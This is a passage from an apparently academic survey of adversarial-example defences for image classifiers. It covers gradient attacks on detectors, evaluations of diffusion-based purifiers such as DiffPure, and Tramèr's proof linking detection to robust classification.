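| Orthogonal step for the detector | (0, 3) | 0 | −9s |

The sum lowers both losses only if λ is between 2/3 and 4/3. Below that range the classifier's loss dominates and the detector's score rises, and above it the detector's term dominates and the classifier's loss rises. If the classifier's gradient a later shrinks to (0.4, 0), as a cross-entropy gradient can when the classifier is confident, the range becomes 1/15 to 2/15, so no fixed λ lowers both losses at both points.

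Bryniarski and colleagues propose two alternatives. In one, selective gradient descent, the attacker follows the classifier's gradient until the classifier gives the target label, then follows the detector's gradient, switching back if the label changes. The attacker therefore takes no steps to meet a condition that already holds. But a step towards one condition can still undo progress on the other. In the example, lowering L by 16s raises g by 12s.

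Orthogonal gradient descent switches in the same way but first removes the part of each gradient that lies along the other. For the classifier's turn, the direction is

a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b = (4, 0) + (2/3)(−3, 3) = (2, 2)

This is perpendicular to b, so a small step lowers L without changing g. Larger steps can still change g if its gradient varies along the way. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, removing the part along b leaves zero, so the method has no direction to step in.

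The published formula appears to have the two gradients in the projection swapped. As written, it subtracts the part of b that lies along a, which gives (7, 0) in the example. A step in that direction would raise g by 21s, more than a step that ignores the detector would. Bryniarski and colleagues describe the result as perpendicular to the detector's gradient, so they must have intended (2, 2). *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which trains a detector on attacks against it, repeats the formula with the same problem.

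Tramèr and colleagues had already used a loss similar to selective descent against a system with a separate detector for each label. The designers' attack first made the classifier wrong, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong labels, although only the detector for the label the classifier gave could reject the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong label, fooled the classifier into choosing it by a small margin, and then raised only that label's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong label and kept the best result. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, this cut the system's accuracy under attack from 30 to 11 percent.

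### Four detectors at fixed false-positive rates

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The Honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training that attacks tend to find, and rejects images whose activations resemble those patterns.
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network on the classifier's hidden activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with a second one that first transforms the image.
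- SPAM looks for unusual statistics in the differences between neighbouring pixels.

Attack success was measured at a fixed false-positive rate. SR@5 is the share of attacked images that get the target label and pass the detector when its threshold is set to reject 5 percent of clean images. SR@50 is the same measure with the threshold set to reject 50 percent of clean images, which would make most systems useless.

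The attacker had to reach a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than reaching just any wrong label. The table gives success rates in percent for two ℓ∞ budgets. The SPAM tests used ImageNet, and the others used CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Method | SR@5, budget 0.01 | SR@50, budget 0.01 | SR@5, budget 8/255 | SR@50, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Orthogonal | 100 | 93 | 100 | 92 |
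| Honeypot | Selective | 99.8 | 50.5 | 99.6 | 62.8 |
| DLA | Orthogonal | 37.4 | 16.3 | 100 | 71.8 |
| DLA | Selective | 83 | 44.1 | 100 | 86.5 |
| SID | Orthogonal | 93.1 | 76.6 | 100 | 98.4 |
| SID | Selective | 91.1 | 49.1 | 100 | 88.6 |
| SPAM | Orthogonal | 98.8 | 54 | 100 | 62 |

In the original evaluations, attacks with a budget of 0.01 had succeeded 2 percent of the time against Honeypot, at most 13 percent against DLA, at most 9 percent against SID and 3 percent against SPAM. With the larger budget, orthogonal steps succeeded on every image at a 5 percent false-positive rate. Selective steps were more than twice as successful as orthogonal steps against DLA at the smaller budget, but orthogonal steps usually did better against Honeypot and SID.

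Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a reimplementation of SPAM that replaced the original classifier with a small neural network and smoothed the step that rounds pixel differences, so the result mainly shows that the SPAM statistics are easy to imitate. For all four detectors, they compared their attacks with the designers' published results rather than with a carefully tuned weighted sum. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the new steps.

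### Weighted sums can still be stronger

Later designers began using the orthogonal method as a standard test. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022) presents BEYOND, which uses a separate pretrained network to compare an image with altered copies. It checks whether the copies get the same label and whether their internal representations stay similar. An attack that improves one of these tends to worsen the other. BEYOND had 13.8 percent accuracy under an orthogonal attack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 0 percent for the four older detectors.

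*A Few Large Shifts* reports that, with its own detector set to a 5 percent false-positive rate, the same attack failed to produce an undetected error on 33.7 percent of the images the classifier originally labelled correctly. At the smaller budget of 0.01, BEYOND did better on this measure, with 88 percent compared with 75 percent for the newer detector.

In the same paper, PGD on an ordinary weighted sum was a stronger test than orthogonal steps. It lowered the new detector's accuracy to 23.4 percent at λ = 0.25, 22.6 percent at λ = 0.5 and 20.7 percent at λ = 1. The attack was strongest at the highest λ tested, so a higher value might have worked better. The differences at this threshold are small compared with the variation between runs, but λ = 1 was also strongest at every higher false-positive rate.

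The paper also measured how much the classifier's and detector's gradients conflicted. For one of the detector's two component scores, the gradients pointed in partly opposite directions on 99.8 percent of 1,000 images, with a median cosine of −0.76. At that angle, an orthogonal step keeps about 65 percent of the gradient's length. The weighted-sum attack still produced undetected errors on more than three-quarters of the images, so a nearby image can meet both conditions even when the gradients at the starting point conflict strongly.

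The same paper also checked for gradient masking with SimBA, a gradient-free attack, and accuracy under the attack was 97.6 percent. This check is less informative because SimBA used only the classifier's outputs, which leaves open whether an attacker without gradients could evade the detector.

Tables that reuse old results can also leave out the strongest attack. *A Few Large Shifts* reports 62.6 percent accuracy for DLA under orthogonal steps at a budget of 0.01. Bryniarski and colleagues' selective steps had already reduced this to 17 percent.

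*Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) criticises gradient projection more generally. The paper studies small image changes that protect pictures from several generative models at once, so the conflict is between those models rather than between a classifier and a detector. It argues that projection relies on the goals being broadly compatible, and that when they conflict in pixel space, the search may end in a poor compromise.

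Recent detector papers handle these problems differently. *GradID* (2025) reports over 92 percent detection on CIFAR-10 but acknowledges that it focused mainly on non-adaptive attacks. *USAD* (2026) describes an adaptive PGD attack that maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection score. The formula has no weight λ, so the balance between the two terms depends on their scales.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each detector using that detector's own score. On CIFAR-10, 98 to 100 percent of the images that fooled the classifier also got past four simpler detectors, compared with 57 percent for their trained verifier. Most of this difference came from training the verifier on attacks against it. In a test without that training, the bypass rate rose from 54 to 99.8 percent. Three attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget bypassed the verifier at rates of 57.1 to 57.5 percent. All three used gradients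 of the classifier and detector together, so the similar rates are only weak evidence that a different kind of attack would do no better.

### A procedure for testing detectors

These results support the following procedure:

1. The tester chooses a false-positive rate, sets the threshold on clean images, and keeps it fixed.
2. The tester attacks the classifier and the detector separately at a very large budget, to check that the attack works.
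3. The tester attacks both together with selective steps, orthogonal steps and weighted sums. If the strongest λ is at the end of the range, the tester extends the range.
4. The tester tries every wrong label as a target and keeps the best attack for each image.
5. The tester runs the final images through the real system, including any rounding or randomness, and confirms that they are within the budget. The result to report is the share of undetected errors at each of several budgets.
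6. If most attacks still fail, the tester finds out which condition the images do not meet and designs a new attack for it.

The search along a line between two images is one such new attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so passing a fixed set of attacks proves little. Bryniarski and colleagues likewise warn against applying their own method without understanding the defence.

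Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no automated tool could test defences comprehensively. Their example was AutoAttack, which runs a fixed set of attacks and cannot be applied directly to many detectors. A language-model agent can instead read a defence's code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether such agents can break published image defences without human help, a task it calls "hard—but not intractable" for the models of the time.

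## Purification with diffusion models

Defense-GAN replaced each image with a generated one close to it. Other researchers have tried the same idea with better generative models, most successfully with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. With a diffusion purifier, a classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stays near 90 percent, about twice what it is with Defense-GAN. Diffusion purifiers also resist attacks better, though not nearly as well as their designers first reported.

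### PixelDefend

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) searches for a more probable image near the input. It uses a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and so assigns a probability to every image. PixelDefend goes through the image in the same order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a set distance, which is 16 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10.

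Song and colleagues also used the PixelCNN's probabilities to detect attacks. If T of N training images are no more probable than the input, the detector's score is (T + 1)/(N + 1), and a low score suggests an attack. They noted that the PixelCNN easily detects changes that make an image less probable, but not changes that make it more probable. An attacker could therefore evade the detector by raising an image's probability while changing its label.

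On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the PixelDefend paper reported 46 percent accuracy with its defense under the strongest attack it tested, compared with 0 percent for the undefended classifier. The paper also tried to attack the purifier and classifier together, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem with BPDA and cut accuracy to 9 percent. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness.

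### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses a diffusion model trained only on clean images. Such a model normally creates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffPure starts partway, from the input with some noise added:

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε

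Here xₐ is the input, which may be adversarial, and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The defender chooses t\* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise). As t\* rises, α falls from 1 towards 0. The system then runs the denoising process back to t = 0, adding a little fresh noise at each step, and classifies the result.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t\* to 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks. With a standard noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, so the image keeps 95 percent of its contrast. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a pixel scale of −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise at each pixel is roughly five times as large.

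This comparison overstates the noise's effect. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 pixel values by 0.06 has an ℓ2 length of about 3.3, while random noise typically moves the image only about 0.32 in that direction. The noise cannot hide the perturbation by itself, so the denoiser also has to remove it as a pattern that natural images lack.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images steadily more alike, which favours a large t\*. But noise also destroys the content that the classifier needs. Their second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x with high probability:

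‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁√(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂γ

The perturbation is δ, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ grows with t\*. This bound is lowest at t\* = 0, where the system does nothing, so it reflects only the harm from adding noise. It is also loose. At t\* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the middle term alone exceeds 26, while the perturbation's length is at most 3.5.

As t\* rose in the experiments, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The best value depended on the attack, which a defender does not know in advance. Defense-GAN had the same problem with its number of search steps.

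### Comparison with the search for z\*

| | Defense-GAN | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random latent vectors | The input with noise added |
| Each step | Brings the generated image closer to the input | Removes noise, without using the input again |
| Possible results | Only images in the generator range | Any image, but natural ones are more likely |
| Randomness | Only in the starting vectors | At the start and in every step |
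| Final choice | The closest of several results | The only result |
| Rejection | Optional, by reconstruction error | None |

A perfect denoiser would choose its result at random, with probabilities given by Bayes' rule:

Pr(x̂) ∝ p(x̂) · exp(−‖x̂ − u‖² / 2s²)

Here p is the probability density of natural images, u is the noisy input rescaled to full contrast, and s² = (1 − α)/α. The result must therefore be both natural and close to the noisy input. Defense-GAN looks only for the closest image in the generator's range, however strange it is. With a perfect denoiser, DiffPure would usually replace a strange image with a more natural one nearby.

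GDMP, a later, guided version of this method, uses the input again during denoising by pulling the image towards it. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that this guidance helped the attacker. Under attack, GDMP's accuracy was 38 percent without guidance, 24 percent with guidance based on squared pixel distance, and 7 percent with guidance based on structural similarity. Guidance probably brings back some of the perturbation, much as very long Defense-GAN searches began to copy it.

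None of these purifiers rejects images, so every wrong label is an undetected error.

### The original claims

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack. Because DiffPure's output varies between runs, they averaged the gradients from 20 runs at each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, DiffPure had 70.6 percent accuracy, compared with 65.2 percent for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size that used no extra data. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, it had 41 to 44 percent accuracy with three classifiers.

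The DiffPure paper also reports tests with attacks that a classifier had not been trained against. A classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 49 percent accuracy against those attacks, 19 percent against ℓ2 attacks, and 5 percent against StAdv, which shifts pixels instead of changing their values. With DiffPure, which was not trained on any attack, accuracy against the same three attacks was 70, 71 and 55 percent.

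Another test compared DiffPure with purifiers built on a modern GAN. The classifier had to tell whether a celebrity was wearing glasses, and the attacker had a budget of 16/255. A gradient search for the latent vector, as in Defense-GAN, gave 11 percent accuracy under attack. An encoder that estimated the vector in one pass gave 75 percent, and DiffPure gave 89 to 91 percent.

This comparison used BPDA with the identity function, which probably favours DiffPure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially, so the identity function is a poor approximation of them. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim measured 81 percent accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA but 47 percent under an attack with better gradients.

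### Stronger tests

Two later papers also examined how many runs a tester should count. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) ran each attacked image through the purifier ten times. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) did the same after correcting errors in earlier gradient code. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The results in the first two rows come from a smaller classifier than the others.

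| Test | Attack | An image counts as correct if | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One run is correct | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened denoising | One run is correct | 46.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Selective attack | Average over ten runs | 42.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Selective attack | All ten runs are correct | 22.7 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | All ten runs are correct | 17.2 |
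| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | The majority label is correct | 39.5 |

These tests used 256 or 512 images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The fall from 70.6 to 17.2 percent is due to both better attacks and a stricter way of counting.

Accuracy also fell on ImageNet. Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure with two classifiers, using a perturbation budget of 4/255 and eight runs per image. Accuracy was 12 and 21 percent when every run had to be correct, and 30 and 33 percent by majority vote.

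### Inaccurate gradients

Computing DiffPure's gradient normally requires storing the results of every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recomputes these results while working backwards. Numerical errors can make the recomputed results differ from the originals, which makes the gradient wrong.

Lee and Kim instead approximated the denoising process with fewer, larger steps so that they could compute the gradient directly. This lowered DiffPure's accuracy under the same PGD attack from 74 to 47 percent. The choice of attack also mattered, since accuracy was still 64 percent under AutoAttack with the new gradients. Under their stronger attack, a version with five denoising steps was most accurate at a noise level of about t\* = 0.2, twice DiffPure's setting.

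An attacker with enough time can avoid the approximation by saving a few intermediate images and recomputing the rest exactly. *ADBM* (2024) used this method with PGD and many EOT samples and measured 45.8 percent accuracy, whereas Lee and Kim measured 51.1 percent for the larger classifier.

Even supposedly exact gradients can be wrong. Kassis and colleagues found code that used slightly different time steps to compute the image and its gradient. Other code averaged too few random runs or ignored part of the effect of guidance. With these problems fixed, ten attack steps lowered DiffPure's single-run accuracy to 48 percent, compared with 62 percent in an earlier evaluation.

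MimicDiffusion shows how much a missing gradient can inflate a defense's measured robustness. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising, so it resembles Defense-GAN more closely than DiffPure does. Its designers reported 92.7 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives to compute how the input affects it, and standard software does not compute these by default. When Kassis and colleagues included them, accuracy fell to 26 percent, measured by majority vote over 128 runs.

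They also argue from a theorem that accurate gradients defeat the principle behind diffusion purification. In the theorem, they treat the denoiser's weights as if they depended on the input, and they conclude that an attacker in effect changes those weights to produce adversarial images. The real weights stay fixed, though the denoiser's output does depend on the input. The theorem explains how an attack can work through the denoiser, but only the experiments measure how often it succeeds within a given budget.

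### Randomness

Much of DiffPure's apparent robustness comes from randomness. When Nie and colleagues used the same diffusion model with a denoising process that adds no fresh noise, accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 89 to 91 percent, but accuracy under attack fell from 71 to 40 percent.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests diffusion-based purifiers by letting the attacker know the random noise in advance. It concludes that they rely mostly on randomness to avoid effective attacks and cannot remove adversarial perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also finds that purification rarely restores the original image and more often weakens or redirects the perturbation.

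Unpredictable noise still helps against an attacker who has one attempt. No real attacker can know what noise the system will draw next, so measuring accuracy against an attacker who does know tests how the defence works but doesn't estimate its accuracy in use.

Randomness also makes the attacker's search harder. If half of the possible runs give a wrong label when a pixel gets brighter and the other half when it gets darker, the average gradient is close to zero, even though either change would fool half the runs. Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to runs that share a weakness and mostly ignore the rest. Their attack reduced DiffPure's average accuracy over ten runs to 42.5 percent, compared with 52.7 percent under ordinary PGD with EOT.

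Kassis and colleagues dispute that this selection helps once the gradients are correct. By majority vote, it fooled DiffPure on only three more images out of 256 than the ordinary attack did, and it did worse than the ordinary attack against GDMP. But when all ten runs had to be correct, selection left DiffPure with 10.2 percent accuracy instead of 17.2 percent. They attribute such differences to chance, but a gap of 18 images is rather large for that. Their evidence is stronger against *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds losses on the intermediate images. The ordinary attack with correct gradients did better than DiffAttack by both measures against DiffPure on ImageNet.

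### One run or many

The right way to count successful attacks depends on what the attacker can do. Suppose an altered image gets a wrong label on 30 percent of runs. An attacker who submits it once succeeds 30 percent of the time, but one who submits it ten times succeeds at least once 97 percent of the time if the runs are independent. If the defender instead runs the purifier ten times and takes a majority vote, the attacker needs at least six wrong labels, which happens only about 5 percent of the time.

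The ten-run figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep resubmitting a spam image, since one success is enough. The average is the better measure for an attacker with a single attempt. Voting protects images that fail on a minority of runs, but not those that always fail, and it multiplies the computation needed for an already slow defence.

Counting the worst of ten runs also lowers measured clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure labelled clean images correctly on 91 percent of runs, but only 77 percent of images were labelled correctly on all ten. Their 22.7 percent accuracy under attack should therefore be compared with 77 percent. The 89 percent clean accuracy that Kassis and colleagues list beside their own worst-of-ten result probably comes from single runs.

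### Changes that look small but exceed the budget

Majority voting did not help against another attack by Kassis and colleagues. This attack spreads changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels, because the purifier's noise easily covers changes that vary sharply from one pixel to the next. It limits LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look, instead of the ℓ∞ size of the change. With the LPIPS limit at 0.05, DiffPure and GDMP had 0 to 3.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

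These results are not comparable with those for 8/255, because the attacker may change individual pixels by more. The attack also reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure to 0.8 percent, so the weakness is not specific to diffusion models. But this was an attack nobody had prepared for, and DiffPure's main attraction was that it would work against such attacks.

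### The best case for diffusion purifiers

DiffPure still had 39.5 percent accuracy by majority vote under the strongest ordinary attack in Kassis and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 test. This is far better than PixelDefend's 9 percent, and DiffPure did not require retraining the classifier. It does better against smaller changes. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Wang and colleagues measured 74 percent average accuracy over ten runs, though only 41 percent of images were classified correctly in all ten.

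Lee and Kim also built a stronger purifier. It adds and removes noise eight times, with less noise in the early rounds, and combines the predictions from ten runs. On ImageNet with an attack budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 42 percent, compared with 39 percent for both DiffPure and the best adversarially trained classifier they tested. Their ImageNet attack took only 20 steps, so a longer one might reverse that small lead. On CIFAR-10, the purifier's accuracy was 56 percent, compared with 66 percent for adversarial training.

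Combining purification with adversarial training does not reliably help. Lee and Kim tested an adversarially trained classifier that had 69 percent accuracy by itself. Purifying its inputs lowered this to 58 percent at t\* = 0.1 and 53 percent at t\* = 0.2. Such a classifier already resists small perturbations, and purification adds errors. Nie and colleagues had reported an improvement from the same kind of combination, but tested it with the weaker adjoint gradients.

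Diffusion purifiers work best when the attacker does not know about them. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) attacked an ImageNet classifier with AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 4/255, which cut its accuracy to zero. The best purifier in the test restored it to 65.6 percent, close to its 69.0 percent on clean images. Purification could therefore help against attacks copied from elsewhere.

Papers on newer designs have begun to include harder tests. *TARO* (2026) uses the smooth attack from DiffBreak, which reduces a DiffPure baseline to 0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and reports that its purifier remains substantially more robust. The purifier also resists images made to fool that baseline, but this is weaker evidence because those images were not designed to fool TARO.

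Recent papers do not share a standard test. *NADD* (2026) uses PGD with EOT and measures accuracy under attack on 512 images. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, but uses it with full gradients so that its results can be compared with those for adversarial training. The papers' accuracy figures are therefore hard to compare, even for the same dataset and budget.

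A different approach gives a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. Kassis and colleagues note that such guarantees for diffusion purifiers cover only small ℓ2 perturbations and require thousands of runs per image.

### Reconstruction error as a detector

Defense-GAN could reject an image whose reconstruction error exceeded a threshold θ. Diffusion models can produce a similar score, and several recent detectors use one to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. Attacks on these detectors show how easily an attacker can manipulate the score, although the detectors do not look for adversarial examples.

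DIRE, a method for detecting AI-generated images, turns an image into noise with a diffusion model, rebuilds it and measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. A diffusion model usually rebuilds generated images more accurately than real ones, so a low error suggests that an image is fake. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) argues that the many steps of adding and removing noise also weaken adversarial perturbations. It reports that adding DIRE to adversarial training made detectors much more robust when the test images came from a different dataset.

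Later results contradict this. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) finds that when the attacker has full access, imperceptible changes reduce the accuracy of detectors of this kind to nearly random. The altered images also fool other detectors and work across generative models, and neither adversarial training nor diffusion purification stops them. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) shows that small changes also defeat detectors that measure the error of an image generator's own autoencoder, again by raising that error.

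To get past Defense-GAN's threshold θ, an attacker must change the classifier's label while keeping the reconstruction error low. This is probably harder than raising the error, so attacks that raise it do not show that a similar threshold would fail with a diffusion model. But a random purifier also changes clean images, and differently each time, so the defender would have to set the threshold loosely enough to accept them. An attacker could then add the reconstruction error to the loss, as Carlini and Wagner did against MagNet, and use the same gradients through the denoising process that already work against DiffPure.

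## Whether detection is easier than correct classification

Researchers turned to detectors because rejecting an altered image seemed easier than labelling it correctly. Detection within a given perturbation budget cannot be harder than classification within the same budget, because a classifier that labels every nearby version of an image correctly already does all that a detector has to do. A detector can also succeed where no classifier could. For example, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any MNIST digit into a uniform grey square, which a detector could reject but nobody could label.

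The number of broken detectors suggests that detection has a smaller advantage over correct classification than it seems to. Carlini and Wagner concluded in 2017 that adversarial examples were much harder to detect than researchers had appreciated. Tramèr later proved that the advantage is limited, because any detector that works against perturbations up to a given size can be turned into a classifier that works against perturbations up to half that size, although the classifier may take impossibly long to run.

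### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a system with a detector is robust on an image x at ε = 8/255. It labels x correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every image within 8/255 of x. An attacker now changes x into x̂, moving each pixel value by at most 4/255. The new classifier labels x̂ in three steps:

1. It runs the system on x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the classifier returns the system's label.
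2. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and returns that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

If the system accepts x̂ in step 1, the label is right, because x̂ is within 8/255 of x. If the classifier reaches step 2, the search cannot come up empty, because x itself is within 4/255 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

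d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255

so the system's label for x′ is also right. The classifier therefore labels every version of x within 4/255 correctly, without knowing which image was the original.

The argument works for any ε and any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It also applies to each image separately, so if the original system fails on 30 percent of images at ε, the new classifier fails on at most 30 percent at ε/2. The new classifier is at least as accurate as the original system on clean images, because it copies every label the system gives. The proof depends on counting a rejected clean image as a failure, because otherwise the search in step 2 might find nothing.

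Tramèr compares the result to error-correcting codes, which have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because turning one codeword into the other takes three flips. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest codeword. Two flips can turn 000 into 110, which is closer to 111.

### Why the search may be infeasible

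In step 2, each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can move up or down by up to four 8-bit steps. Each value therefore has up to nine possibilities, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. A gradient search would be much faster but could miss every accepted image, because the detector is usually a neural network and the set of images it accepts has no simple shape.

A gradient search would still be a useful test of the detector. If the search found an accepted image with the wrong label, that image would be within 8/255 of the original, so it would be an undetected error.

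For some tasks, the search may be infeasible. In the signature scheme of Garg and colleagues, the detector only has to check whether a signature is valid, but the classifier implied by Tramèr's theorem would have to search nearby inputs for a valid one. The theorem therefore does not rule out tasks that have an efficient detector but no efficient robust classifier.

The theorem does extend impossibility results that apply to all classifiers, however slow. If no classifier can be both accurate on clean data and robust at ε, then no detector can be both accurate and robust at 2ε. (The paper states this corollary for ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

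### From a classifier to a detector

The reduction also works in the other direction. Suppose a classifier labels every image within 4/255 of x correctly. The defender can turn it into a detector for a budget of 8/255 by rejecting an image x̂ if any image within 4/255 of x̂ gets a different label.

Suppose this detector accepts an x̂ within 8/255 of x. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within 4/255 of both. It has the correct label because it is close to x, and the same label as x̂ because the detector accepted x̂, so the label of x̂ is correct. Tramèr states the theorem for any distance measure, but the proof relies on this midpoint, which always exists for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but not for every other measure.

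A detector built this way rejects every clean image on which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. In 2021, the best classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data had about 79 percent accuracy under attack at 4/255. A detector built from it would be right on about 79 percent of clean images and robust on those same images at 8/255. A better detector at 8/255 would imply that a better classifier exists at 4/255.

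### Auditing detectors without attacking them

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. Suppose one paper reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90 percent robust accuracy at 4/255, and another reports a system with a detector that is robust on 90 percent of images at 8/255. Readers would immediately doubt the first claim, because it is 11 percentage points above the best known result. The second claim implies the first, though it looks more modest, except that the implied classifier may take longer to run.

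Most detector papers do not report robust accuracy, so Tramèr estimated it by adding up the possible failures. Raghuram and colleagues, for example, paired their detector with a CIFAR-10 classifier that had a 5 percent error rate on clean images. The detector missed at most 19 percent of adaptive attacks limited to an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.0, and it rejected at most 20 percent of clean images. If no image fails in more than one way, the system is robust on 100 − 5 − 19 − 20, or 56 percent, of images. Any overlap would raise that figure, so 56 percent is a lower bound on the robust accuracy the paper claims.

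The table shows seven of the results, including one for a detector by Miller and colleagues. The last two columns give robust accuracy, in percent, at half the detector's budget.

| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied classifier | Best known classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.5 | 98 | 94 |
| *GAT* | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.7 | 90 | 66 |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.7 | 43 | 36 |
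| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56 | 10 |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66 | 79 |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 67 | 54 |

For 12 of the 14 detectors in the audit, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. None of the 12 papers mentioned such a breakthrough, so either it had gone unnoticed or the detectors were weaker than reported. Attacks had already shown that several of them, including Grosse's detector and Feature Squeezing, were weaker than reported. The audit's suspicion rests only on published numbers, so a reader can apply the same check to a new detector as soon as its paper appears.

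The margins vary widely. One ImageNet detector implied 7 percent accuracy, a small improvement on the best classifier's 5 percent. Raghuram's detector implied 74 percent on MNIST, where the best classifier had zero. The attacker's ℓ2 budget in that test was 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could usually submit a real picture of a different digit, and a detector would have no basis for rejecting it.

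Many of the papers tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treats their detection rates as claims about the worst case, though some designers may have intended narrower claims.

Passing the audit doesn't show that a detector works. The detector by Roth and colleagues passed because 66 percent is below 79, even though the attack that matched natural images' logits, averaged over noise, had already got every image past it.

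### Could a slow classifier be much better?

The audit's weak point is that the implied classifier may be too slow to run. Perhaps unlimited computing time would make robust classification easy. A detector could then imply an excellent classifier that is too slow to use, even if the detector's reported results were correct.

Tramèr replies that a shortage of data rather than computing power seems to limit robust classifiers. The reduction takes the detector as already trained and needs no extra training images. Researchers have proved that in one artificial task, separating two Gaussian distributions, robustness requires more data no matter how much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100 percent robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalizing that robustness to new images. The implied classifier also uses its extra computation only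 when it labels an image, which is probably less useful than unlimited computation during training.

This makes a large gain from slow classifiers unlikely, but Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has proved it impossible. So if a detector's claimed robustness implies an implausibly robust classifier, that is a reason to look for a stronger attack, and finding one would disprove the claim.

### Comparing two answers

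*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection with mitigation in a three-round game. A defender trains a model f and gives it to an attacker, the attacker sends back a batch of inputs, and the defender responds. In detection, the defender only decides whether to flag the batch as suspicious, and keeps f's answers if it does not. In mitigation, the defender may also replace f's answers with new ones. SafetyNet resembles detection, and Defense-GAN with a rejection threshold resembles mitigation.

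Both kinds of defence must meet three conditions, each with high probability:

- Correctness: f has a low error rate on natural inputs.
- Completeness: the defender does not flag natural inputs.
- Soundness: if the defender does not flag the attacker's batch, the final answers have a low error rate.

The definitions set no perturbation budget, so the attacker may send any inputs. They do limit computing time and the number of labelled examples each side may draw. The defender can also keep secret some information from training.

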